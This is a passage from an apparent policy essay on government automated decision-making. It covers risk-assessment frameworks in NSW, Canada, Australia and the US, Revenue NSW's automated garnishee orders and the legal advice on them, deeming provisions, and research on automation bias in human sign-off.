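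Before launch, the team consults one more group and gains one mitigation point, which brings its mitigation score to 60 out of 75. That is exactly 80%, enough to qualify for the deduction. The raw score falls from 92 to 78.2, or 46% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. The department may now let the model refuse a tenant without an official looking at the application, even though the model hasn't changed and a wrong refusal does the tenant just as much harm.

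This can happen to any system with a raw score between 87 and 99. A department can also earn the deduction without consulting the people affected. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 75 mitigation points, so a department could score zero on it and still reach 60 through other measures.

A difference of a few points in the risk score can have the same effect. With no deduction, a raw score of 84 is just under 50% and Level II, while 88 is 52% and Level III. The instructions tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A team that hasn't investigated a problem can therefore end up at a lower level than one that investigated and found it. New South Wales was more cautious in 2022, when it told teams to treat unanswered questions as midrange risk, begin with a pilot and watch closely for harm.

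The weights are also questionable if the purpose is to decide when a person is needed. A system with the maximum score for both decision type and impact would have 60 points, 36% of the maximum possible. It would surely score more points elsewhere, since a decision with such serious effects is likely to use personal data. But it would need about 27 more to reach Level III, so the tenant's right to a human decision would depend partly on the project's data and software.

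There are reasonable arguments for the Canadian approach. In any scheme with levels, a small difference in score can change the requirements, and the deduction gives departments a reason to build safeguards they might otherwise skip. A department also can't lower its level just by carrying out the measures the level requires, because it has to complete a new assessment. Still, Canada could keep the incentive and avoid the worst result if mitigation reduced paperwork but the raw score determined whether a human must make the decision.

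### Federal rules in Australia and the United States

The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, version 2.0, took effect on 15 December 2025. According to a summary by ACS, the professional association for Australia's technology workers, a use is in scope if its failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm, or if the system influences administrative decisions, affects the public without human review, or uses sensitive data. Agencies must assess the impact of every such use. If the risk is high, a board or senior executive must oversee the use, and the agency must review it every year and report the remaining risks to the Digital Transformation Agency, which leads federal digital policy.

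As in New South Wales, a lack of human review brings more scrutiny, but the summary mentions no level at which a person must decide. Much of the policy is also new. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set 15 June 2026 as the start date for the first new mandatory requirement and December 2026 for the rest. A Department of Social Services transparency statement, collected by ANU Cybernetics at the Australian National University, still described the department's assessment of AI uses as "In development", with a date of 1 December 2026. In June the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a federal AI Review Committee to support agencies with higher-risk uses.

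The United States classifies AI systems by the effect of the decisions they inform instead of a points score. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that doesn't is supposed to stop using the system, although its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

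This is less precise than Canada's 169 points, and officials will disagree about what counts as a "principal basis". But a team can't change the category by consulting one more group.

### Whether the ratings are reliable

The people who fill in an assessment usually want the system they are assessing. The NSW Government presented the 2026 redesign as a replacement for "lengthy, subjective self-assessments", yet Digital NSW's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still calls the AIAF a self-assessment framework. Both descriptions are fair, because the tool now calculates the rating but uses answers the team supplies. If the team reports that staff review the model's recommendations, the tool cannot detect that they spend only ten seconds on each one.

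CSIRO's designers focused the tool's questions on the conditions that create risk rather than on whether a team had used a particular safeguard. They did this to keep the tool manageable and adaptable, but it may also give teams fewer chances to simply answer "yes". The designers also tested the logic on more than 2,400 AI uses and found that it consistently identified the high-risk ones, though only 20 of those uses were reference cases with a known rating. CSIRO gives no error rate, and it helped to build the tool it was testing.

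The test also mainly measures whether the tool produces the right rating when given the right answers, which busy officials may not provide. Even the two independent researchers who rated state systems under the 2024 version agreed only about half the time. An agency's own team would know much more about its system than the researchers did, but would also have a stake in the result.

Auditors have found problems with agencies' own assessments. Revenue NSW carried out what it called detailed risk assessments of its AI and automation in 2023 and 2025, but some had incomplete risk ratings and lacked detail about controls, according to Cyber Daily. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examined ten agencies with significant AI use or potential. IDM reports that 13 of 15 projects had been assessed under the framework and the other two predated it, but these figures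 do not show whether the assessments were accurate.

Outside review would help check agencies' self-assessments. Canadian systems at Level II and above must undergo peer review, under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and anyone can read the published assessment. To make departments take more responsibility for their answers, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the later amendments, added a duty to approve the final results as well as complete and publish them. In Western Australia, agencies send their self-assessments to a central digital office for inclusion in a government AI register, according to the WA Government. In New South Wales, the Committee provides outside scrutiny of high-risk and critical-risk systems, but it will not see a system that a team has wrongly described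 as low risk.

Even an honest team can only assess the uses it foresees. If officials start using a letter-writing tool to read evidence, its purpose has changed and the agency must run the AIAF again. But the officials may not see this as a new use, and the person who completed the original form may have moved to another job. Canada requires scheduled reviews as well as reviews after a change, so a department may discover the new use even if nobody reports it.

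Registers should also help, provided they include systems that no one has assessed. The Audit Office found that all ten agencies had an AI register, but four covered only AI that had gone through the framework. Such a register can't reveal the systems that the agency missed. The August 2026 policy addresses this by requiring agencies to register every use first. The Audit Office also recommended that agencies assess all AI solutions that require assessment, including existing ones, by 30 June 2027, because the current guidance applies throughout a system's life.

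### What faster assessment achieves

The original framework took "upwards of 40 hours", according to Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI, who put the new assessment at 15 minutes in the Digital NSW interview. The government's announcement gave a figure of less than 30 minutes, down from days. Both estimates come from the government that designed the tool, and they compare different amounts of work. Fifteen minutes is enough to answer the 16 questions, but the team behind a high-risk chatbot would still have to arrange the privacy, cyber security and legal reviews and prepare for the Committee, which will take far longer than half an hour. The large time saving is for low-risk systems, where the quick assessment may be nearly all the work.

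The case for saving time there is good. CSIRO found that the old process involved experts too early or too often, which left them less time for the assessments that mattered. iTnews' *NSW auditor* reports that an earlier audit counted 357 AI tools, some of them still pilots, at 21 of 26 large state agencies. At 40 hours each, assessing them all would take more than 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person, and at 15 minutes each it would take about 90 hours. Not every tool would need the full process, but a privacy lawyer who spends a week assessing a meeting-transcription tool has less time to assess a model that helps decide who keeps their housing.

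I think this reply answers the complaint that 15 minutes is too short. A long form doesn't make a team more honest, and a form that takes a week gives people a reason to avoid it. The reply is less convincing for systems that the tool wrongly rates as low risk, because an expert might have noticed the mistake in the time saved. CSIRO's safety-net layer may catch some of these systems, but only if the answers contain a warning sign. The state could find out how often the tool makes this mistake by having experts reassess a random sample of low-rated systems each year. Checking 20 systems at the old rate of 40 hours each would take 800 hours, a small part of what the faster process could save.

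## Who may lawfully make an automated decision

An agency can complete the AI Assessment Framework and follow all the AI Review Committee's advice, but still act unlawfully when its computer makes a decision. If Parliament gave a power to a person, an ethics policy or risk rating cannot transfer it to a computer. Revenue NSW was slow to accept this. From January 2016 to March 2019, its software ordered banks to hand over the money of people with unpaid fines, and no official decided whether to issue those orders.

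### How a power reaches an official

Suppose that under a statute the head of a housing department "may" cancel a rent subsidy "if satisfied" that the tenant is no longer in hardship. The department head can delegate this power only to the people the statute allows. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021), an agency cannot give or delegate a statutory function to a machine, although an authorised person may use one to help. So a program can add up the tenant's payslips, and an official can rely on the total.

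The word "satisfied" requires the official to reach a conclusion about hardship, and the power to cancel the subsidy doesn't exist until they do. Putting the official's name on the letter isn't enough. Lawyers call this a subjective jurisdictional fact, because the power depends on the official's state of mind. If a program labels the tenant "no longer in hardship" and the system cancels the subsidy overnight, no official has reached the required conclusion.

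"May" normally gives the official discretion. An official who is satisfied that the hardship is over could still leave the subsidy in place for another month because the tenant is about to have surgery. Officials can follow a policy for ordinary cases, but they must stay willing to depart from it. A program that cancels every subsidy meeting its criteria for cancellation applies the policy without exceptions, so the tenant's surgery has no effect on the decision.

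Where the law only sets an income limit, the decision-maker doesn't have to reach a state of mind or make a choice, so the legal case for requiring a person to decide is much weaker.

### Revenue NSW's garnishee orders

In New South Wales, only courts used to be able to make garnishee orders, which take a debt straight from a bank account or wages. Since 1998 the state's fines agency has been able to make them itself. At first, staff issued each order by hand. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), a case study written with the agency's help, describes the two computer systems that replaced this manual process.

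The Fines Enforcement System was a database of people with unpaid fines, what they owed and what Revenue NSW had already tried. The Debt Profile Report, despite its name, was a program that applied more than 130 rules to more than 120 pieces of information about each person and picked the next step, such as a text message, a garnishee order or the seizure of property. It didn't use machine learning. Every night Revenue NSW sent the four biggest banks a file with thousands of names, birth dates, addresses and amounts. The banks, which had also automated nearly all of their part, looked for matching accounts and transferred the money.

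The number of garnishee orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The 2018–19 orders involved only about 237,500 people, because Revenue NSW often didn't know where somebody banked and tried one bank after another. The amount it recovered through the orders grew far less than the number of orders, from $10.1 million in 2012–13 to $11.5 million in 2019–20, although it suspended the system for the last three months of 2019–20. It issued more than a million bank orders that year and so recovered roughly $11 per order. The method therefore only made sense if each order cost almost nothing to issue.

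Until August 2016, an order could empty a bank account. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) describes complaints from people who found out at the cash register that they couldn't pay for groceries, or who couldn't buy a ticket home. The agency offered an initial $100 refund for hardship, and some people said its staff had suggested borrowing from relatives. Scott Johnston, the head of Revenue NSW, has pointed out that people receive at least three notices over 90 days before the agency considers an order (*Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston*). These notices warn that enforcement may follow but don't give the date when money will be taken, and people typically learned of an order when they saw that the money was gone.

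Revenue NSW then told the banks to leave a protected minimum in each account, at first $447.70 and by 2021 $523.10. In 2018 it added the model that predicts which people are vulnerable. These changes probably spared many people hardship, since refund requests fell from 1,963 in 2015–16 to 431 in 2019–20, but they did not address who was making the orders.

Under section 73 of the state's Fines Act, the Commissioner of Fines Administration, who also heads Revenue NSW, "may" make a garnishee order, but "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement against the person. In the cases the system handled, the Act authorised enforcement if the fine was still unpaid 21 days after the Commissioner had asked the state's transport agency to act against the person's licence or vehicle registration. The Commissioner can delegate the power to make these orders to anyone employed in the public service.

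In December 2018 the Ombudsman's office suggested that Revenue NSW get legal advice on the issue. The agency instead added a human sign-off in March 2019, which it believed removed any doubt. The Ombudsman was not convinced and hired two barristers, James Emmett SC and Myles Pulsford.

In an October 2020 opinion, which the NSW Ombudsman published in full, counsel concluded that under the original system no authorised person had reached the required state of satisfaction or made the orders. Counsel could not identify any human decision-maker. They also thought that officials could not lawfully authorise orders in advance, to take effect whenever the software produced a certain result, even if people wrote the rules and a senior executive approved them.

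### Approving thousands of orders at once

From March 2019 an official received one report a day covering everybody the software had selected. The report for 23 March 2020 covered 7,386 people. It showed whether they all met 11 conditions, such as being between 18 and 70, and whether any of them fell under 16 exclusions, such as being bankrupt or in custody. Each item had a green or red light. If every light was green, the official approved the orders and the file went to the banks.

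The lights were almost always green because the software had already used the same rules to choose the people. A green light therefore gave the official very little information beyond the selection itself, though a red one could usefully reveal a coding mistake.

Counsel accepted that an official now made the orders, but doubted that the official was satisfied of the matters the Act required. One item on the report was labelled "Period for Issue after EN". Counsel couldn't tell whether this referred to the 21 days in the Act, or whether the official knew what it referred to. They also thought it unlawful to approve orders simply because the lights were green, since splitting a computer's answer into 27 smaller answers did not make it a person's reasoning.

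Counsel did not insist that somebody read every file. The system only handled people against whom the Act appeared to require some kind of enforcement, and an official could decide their cases in batches. The official could even leave the files unread, after considering what sort of information they might contain and reasonably concluding that it would make no difference. Counsel added that a court might not treat the defects as serious in these cases. A breach normally makes a decision invalid only if following the law could have led to a different result, and some kind of enforcement was close to compulsory.

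Revenue NSW rewrote the report in May 2021 and again in March 2022. The last version explained what every light meant, stated that the official was satisfied that the Act authorised enforcement, and noted that the official could choose another kind of enforcement. It also had a box to tick in confirmation. In May 2023 Emmett and another colleague advised that the process still didn't comply with the Act, but three months later the state's Solicitor General advised that it did.

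Emmett and the Solicitor General disagreed mostly about what the official had to consider. Emmett believed the official must choose between a garnishee order, seizing property and a charge on land, and by then he leaned towards the view that the official could also decide to do nothing. The Solicitor General believed the official only had to be satisfied that enforcement was authorised. If that is right, the 2022 report contained everything the official needed. The Solicitor General saw no fixed limit on batch size, but conceded that a court might find it artificial to say anybody can consider thousands of people at once. An official who spent an hour on the 7,386 people would have had about half a second for each.

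The NSW Ombudsman, Paul Miller, adopted the Solicitor General's view. He thought it reasonable for an agency to rely on its own state's Solicitor General, who had also seen Emmett's arguments, whereas Emmett had not seen the Solicitor General's. No court had ruled on the question. The table lists his April 2024 findings on fines.

| Period | The official's part | Advice to the Ombudsman | Ombudsman's finding |
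|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | None when the order went out | Unlawful | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | Approved a daily report on green lights | Concerns not resolved | Wrong, but not shown to be contrary to law |
| From March 2022 | Approved a fuller report and ticked a box | Still not compliant | No adverse finding |

The middle finding is milder than one might expect because Miller had no direct evidence of what the officials had been thinking, and Revenue NSW argued that a poor form doesn't prove a poor decision. That's fair, but a better form doesn't prove a better decision either. The Solicitor General thought a court would probably infer from a ticked box that the official had read and understood the report, leaving the person who lost the money to prove otherwise. Few people will try, since winning would not cancel the fine.

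The Solicitor General had thought it unlikely that Parliament wanted officials to weigh up the alternatives in every case, partly because there were so many cases. Miller also objected that the agency only had so many cases because of technology that did not exist when Parliament passed the Act in 1996. Ministers and members seem not to have mentioned garnishee orders in the debate, and expected the sheriff to seize property, which somebody has to do one household at a time. Unless the power was always bound to involve huge numbers, the Solicitor General's argument is circular, and it would mean that an agency owes each person less thought as it automates more.

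Revenue NSW committed to all of Miller's recommendations, according to the NSW Government. One was to make sure that anything a person had submitted about their circumstances either reached the official or moved the case to manual handling. This matters because, on the legal view that prevailed, the law does not require anyone to open a particular person's file. An official only has to be satisfied about the batch, which is probably less than people expect when they hear a promise that AI won't decide alone.

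### What counts as a decision

Counsel relied partly on *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia tax case in which a computer had produced a letter that its sender never read. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which some $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer discussed the request with them both, typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and had the letter sent.

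The letter, dated 8 December 2014, thanked Pintarich for promising to pay and said that the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, an amount that included estimated interest. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last day. The tax office later refused to waive most of the interest. Its officer testified that he had never decided to waive it, had not seen the letter before it was sent, and could not explain how the sentence about interest came to be in it.

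AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that all three appeal judges agreed the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle everything. Pintarich still lost because the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but no one at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation unlikely to arise very often.

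Justice Kerr dissented. He thought judges should ask whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. The officer had authority to waive the interest, was handling the request, and meant to send a letter about it. Kerr reasoned that if the officer had dictated a letter and signed the typist's version without checking it, nobody would deny that a decision existed. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since many government decisions were already made without human thought. And he worried about the bank, which had relied on the letter when it lent money.

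The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A Tax Institute commentary (2018) described the debate about what counts as a decision as intellectually engaging but practically no help in running a modern tax system. *Deliberation and automation* argues for a more flexible, modern meaning of "decision" in the federal law on judicial review.

Kerr's approach seems better for the public. The majority's test, which requires a human mind, let the agency disown a letter its computer had produced, even though the test sounds as if it protects people from machines. It could also make it harder for someone harmed by a fully automated refusal to get a court to review it, because they might first need to show that there was a "decision". But the test supports the view that Revenue NSW could not exercise a discretion by letting software run, and an agency that could call any output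 a decision would have less reason to involve an official at all. A person should be able to hold an agency to its letter, or challenge it, even if no official considered the matter, and a court should still be able to find that the agency acted unlawfully by leaving the matter to software.

The case also had unusual limits. The tax office did not argue that the letter was a decision made by mistake, an argument that might have allowed it to decide again. Pintarich asked too late to argue that the letter was a binding contract or that the office could not go back on its word. The officer had dealt with the request himself, so the judges did not have to rule on a fully automated system.

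### Deeming provisions

Parliament can avoid much of this by passing a deeming provision, which treats a computer's decision as if a named official had made it. A typical example is section 6A of the federal Social Security (Administration) Act. It lets the department head arrange for computer programs to be used for any purpose for which the department head can make decisions under social security law, and it treats a program's decision as the department head's own. In its questions to counsel, the NSW Ombudsman pointed to this section as a possible model for changing the Fines Act.

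If the housing department had such a provision, its computer could cancel the tenant's subsidy without the department head's involvement, and the law would still treat the head as having made the decision. The tenant would have a decision to challenge and an official accountable for it, and the department could not easily claim, as the tax office did, that there had been no decision.

Counsel suggested another amendment to the Fines Act, which would remove the requirement that the Commissioner be satisfied and make the power depend directly on facts, such as whether the fine is unpaid and 21 days have passed. A court could then check those facts. This is arguably more honest than deeming, because it changes what the law requires instead of treating a requirement as met when nobody met it. But it only works when the test is factual. Parliament would have to define hardship before "in hardship"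 could be such a test, and any definition short enough to code would miss some people.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, advised agencies on provisions for automated decisions in March 2026. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The provision must define which actions the system can take and name a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. That person is usually a minister or the head of the agency. The office also lists the agency itself as an option if it has its own legal personality, although an agency is not a natural person.

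The guidance calls for care in automating decisions that involve judgement, such as whether somebody is a fit and proper person, has made reasonable efforts, or should face an investigation. An agency that wants to automate such decisions should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department, and Senate committees will ask whether the system would apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual treatment. The office doesn't rule out automating these decisions, though, and its notes are not official policy.

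The head of an agency can't know much about one tenant. But the Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies to consider how an official could substitute a different decision, and whether the tenant could then seek merits review of the new decision. These details may matter more to the tenant than who is named as the maker of the original decision.

### Where the law leaves a choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a standard is met, as when an examiner grades an essay. If a law permitted automation, an authority could automatically refuse a permit because an applicant is under 18, but not because a program had rated the applicant unreliable when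 the law left that judgement to the authority.

This rule is clearer than the NSW promise and applies whether or not the software is AI, but it has gaps. It covers only full automation, so it doesn't apply to a system that recommends a refusal to a hurried official. Later laws can make exceptions. Germany also has separate rules for taxes and social benefits, which allow full automation unless something in the case calls for an official. If the software itself has to flag unusual cases, it can easily miss those its designers didn't foresee.

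The law can also introduce discretion after a decision has been automated. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment payments who don't meet requirements such as attending appointments or looking for work. Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials could choose whether to cancel payments and could consider a person's circumstances, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the federal counterpart of the NSW Ombudsman, reported that the system had cancelled 964 people's income support between April 2022 and July 2024 without anyone considering their circumstances.

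These payments come under the same Act as section 6A. On its face, the deeming provision was wide enough to treat the cancellations as the department head's own decisions. But if the law requires a decision-maker to consider why somebody stopped attending appointments, and the program has no field for the reason, attributing the result to a senior official doesn't mean that anybody considered it. The new discretion had no effect until somebody changed the code or switched the program off.

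### The 2026 disability insurance bill

Some lawmakers would respond by authorising automated systems to exercise the discretion itself. On 14 May 2026, the federal government introduced a bill to control the cost of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for Australians with disability. The bill's many measures include permission for automated administrative decisions, along with provisions on fraud, pricing and new ways of planning support, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026).

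The argument was over the scope of that permission. A summary of journalist Karen Barlow's report (Barlow, in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*) describes the bill as explicitly covering decisions that involve discretion, evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. If so, the drafters removed each of the legal obstacles in the Revenue NSW case. Little of Emmett's objection would apply to a law that lets a computer decide whenever an official must be "satisfied".

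The summary calls this the first time the law would allow such automation. That probably goes too far, because section 6A already covers "any purposes" for which the department head may make decisions, and some of those decisions are discretionary. Critics of a system like the Targeted Compliance Framework might argue, however, that Parliament never meant such a general provision to let computers exercise discretion. The bill would mostly settle that point in the agency's favour by explicitly allowing it.

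Critics at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) called the provision a Trojan horse that could lead to another Robodebt, the unlawful automated debt scheme. They were also concerned about its combination with other parts of the bill that would reduce how much of a person's life a decision could take into account. This concern is a strong one, because narrower criteria make a decision easier to automate, and once a computer applies them, no experienced planner is there to notice that they fit someone badly. In a submission on the bill, the university's Human Technology Institute argued that automation may be inappropriate where it makes the lawfulness of a decision difficult or impossible to assess. People with Disability Australia (*National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026) wanted an amendment prohibiting automated decisions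 altogether.

The government defended its plans for automation as modest. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes computers doing "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments", with safeguards and oversight. The department's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) promises "protections and requirements" on how the agency automates decisions.

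There is a good case for automatically paying a physiotherapist's invoice, which takes little or no discretion, and a blanket ban would prevent that too. If that was all the government wanted, it could have listed only claims and payments in the bill. The broad wording would allow a later head of the agency to automate much more, whatever ministers intended in 2026.

An amendment would require the head of the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements on its website at least seven days before they start. This would help researchers and advocates find out what the agency is doing, which has been difficult in New South Wales. It would give participants little protection, because it covers only "certain" arrangements and a week is not long for somebody with an intellectual disability, or the person who helps them, to find a web page, understand it and object. Nothing in the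 department's summary would let anyone stop an arrangement because of an objection.

The bill was still before the Senate on 18 August 2026. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists amendments moved that day, including a ban on providers offering kickbacks to participants.

### Whether deeming empties the ethical rule

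The obvious complaint about deeming provisions is that they make automation lawful by changing a label. When a computer cancels a tenant's subsidy, the provision treats the department head as having made the decision, even though the computer does exactly what it did before. An agency that had promised never to let AI decide alone could then claim that it never had.

The complaint accurately describes what happens to the tenant. If the promise means that a person makes every decision, deeming is a legal fiction that can't satisfy it, because the point was to have somebody look at the case. If it means only that the agency takes responsibility, deeming fully satisfies it, which is a good reason to think that this reading is too weak. If it means that a person must be able to review and change the result, it is satisfied only if the statute or the agency gives an official that power.

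But lawmakers shouldn't give up deeming provisions for this reason. Without one, an agency may still automate the decision, as Revenue NSW did for three years, and the person affected may find it even harder to work out what to challenge. A provision also has to go through Parliament, where committees and disability groups can argue about it before the system starts, a chance nobody outside Revenue NSW had in 2016. When a decision only applies fixed rules, the provision doesn't replace individual judgement, and the main questions are whether the rule is fair and whether the code matches it.

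A deeming provision also permits automation without requiring it. An agency with the legal power to let a computer cancel subsidies can still have officials do it, so an ethics rule could remain as a stricter standard than the law. But once the legal reason for keeping an official has gone, the agency must hold itself to a promise that costs it money. The NSW promise was never in a statute, and a tenant who lost a subsidy would struggle to enforce it in court.

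Parliament could instead write the limit into the provision. It could treat the computer's decision as an official's when the law leaves no choice, and require an official to consider the person's circumstances when the law allows discretion. For benefits, it might also let the computer approve applications but not refuse them, much as the state's seatbelt cameras can clear a driver but not fine one. That would be looser than Germany's section 35a, which also bars fully automatic approvals if they involve discretion. A tenant in obvious hardship would not have to wait for an official to agree, but some people would receive subsidies that an official would have refused. Parliament would have to decide how much it was willing to spend on those subsidies.

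## Whether human sign-off catches errors

Parliament can require an official to consider every refusal, but this helps a tenant only if the official notices when the system is wrong. Officials at Revenue NSW had little chance of noticing errors, because they approved thousands of garnishee orders at a time from a list of green lights. Other agencies give their staff more information, and researchers have tested how well people catch a computer's mistakes in those conditions. Some groups did well, but others followed bad advice or changed correct results.

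### What makes a check more than a formality

Under the European guidelines on the GDPR, an organisation can't avoid the limits on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", and human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which quotes both phrases, adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes a person's involvement meaningful.

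The UK's rules changed on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as more permissive than the old Article 22 because they rely on safeguards instead of a general ban with narrow exceptions. Their test of "no meaningful human involvement" also appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act for police and other law enforcement bodies. On 31 March 2026 the regulator, the ICO, began consulting on a new draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to Chambers' summary for employers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, somebody must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to do so before the decision takes effect.

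The EU's AI Act gives more detail on what that person needs. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many that help decide who gets public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing these systems must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Another paragraph, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires them to understand what the system can and can't do.

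Together, the laws and guidance suggest that an official needs the authority to depart from the AI's result, access to the information behind it, enough time and competence to judge the case, and no reason to fear punishment for disagreeing.

A reviewer's authority to override the system is the easiest of these to check, because it should be written down. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The paper is offered as practical advice rather than legal interpretation. A government can also take the authority away, as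 Australia's did when it removed the override from aged care assessment.

An official needs both information and time to catch an error. One who sees only "income over limit" can't tell that a one-off overtime payment caused the result. The Dutch regulator's guidance implies that the official needs the payslips and whatever the tenant wrote, but nobody can make use of payslips in ten seconds per file. A competent official should also know both the law and the software, for instance what counts as income under the subsidy rules and that the program often misreads overtime.

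Fear of overriding the system is harder to detect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that staff may leave a result alone because they worry about the consequences of overriding one that later proves right. An agency can create this worry without threatening anyone. If officials must write an explanation only when they disagree with the system, agreeing is safer and quicker.

The AI Act's duty to stay aware of automation bias may do little to help officials catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between a system's suppliers and the organisations that use it. A supplier can add an override button and a warning, but the agency decides how many files each official must review in a day.

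Many organisations do not meet these conditions yet. An impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also contacted more than 30 employers about automated hiring tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Those findings concern recruitment, so government agencies may do better or worse.

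### How people respond to a wrong result

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with experience.

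Some people have the opposite problem, called algorithm aversion. They ignore advice that would have helped them, often after seeing the system make a mistake. Besides missing a system's errors, an official can therefore make its results worse by rejecting good advice.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known case against relying on human oversight. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that computers make alone, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require of them.

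In real use, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. When American judges departed from the advice of risk assessment tools, they typically made worse decisions. They often detained people whom the tool had recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help people, and in some studies it made them trust wrong recommendations more.

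According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, participants in a later experiment did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked.

Green's counts are a poor guide to what governments do in general, because ten of the 41 documents concern two controversial groups of American risk tools. Much of the evidence is also about predictions. Judges struggle to spot bad forecasts, which is unsurprising because they can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. It is easier for an official to check whether the system has counted a tenant's overtime correctly, because the answer is in the payslips and the subsidy rules.

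Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for a more specific problem they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In two experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias.

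In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. If officials behave the same way, sign-off would correct fewer of the mistakes that hurt such minorities than of those that hurt other people. An agency that measured only its overall accuracy could miss this difference.

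In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Staff could change a person's profile but rarely did. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, which offered the least help. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, describes a computer-based interview with questions that sounded open but had fixed answers, such as 22 options for a person's main obstacle to returning to work.

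In the Polish government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This suggests that staff did not simply trust the algorithm. *How context matters* (2025), an article on the Polish system, argues that research has concentrated on how individuals think and neglected the conditions they work in. It also reports that policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology all affected how well frontline staff could oversee the system. A clerk who thinks the algorithm is wrong about somebody may have no time to argue, or no reason to expect a manager's support.

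### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence that human sign-off catches errors comes from a software fault in a tool used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

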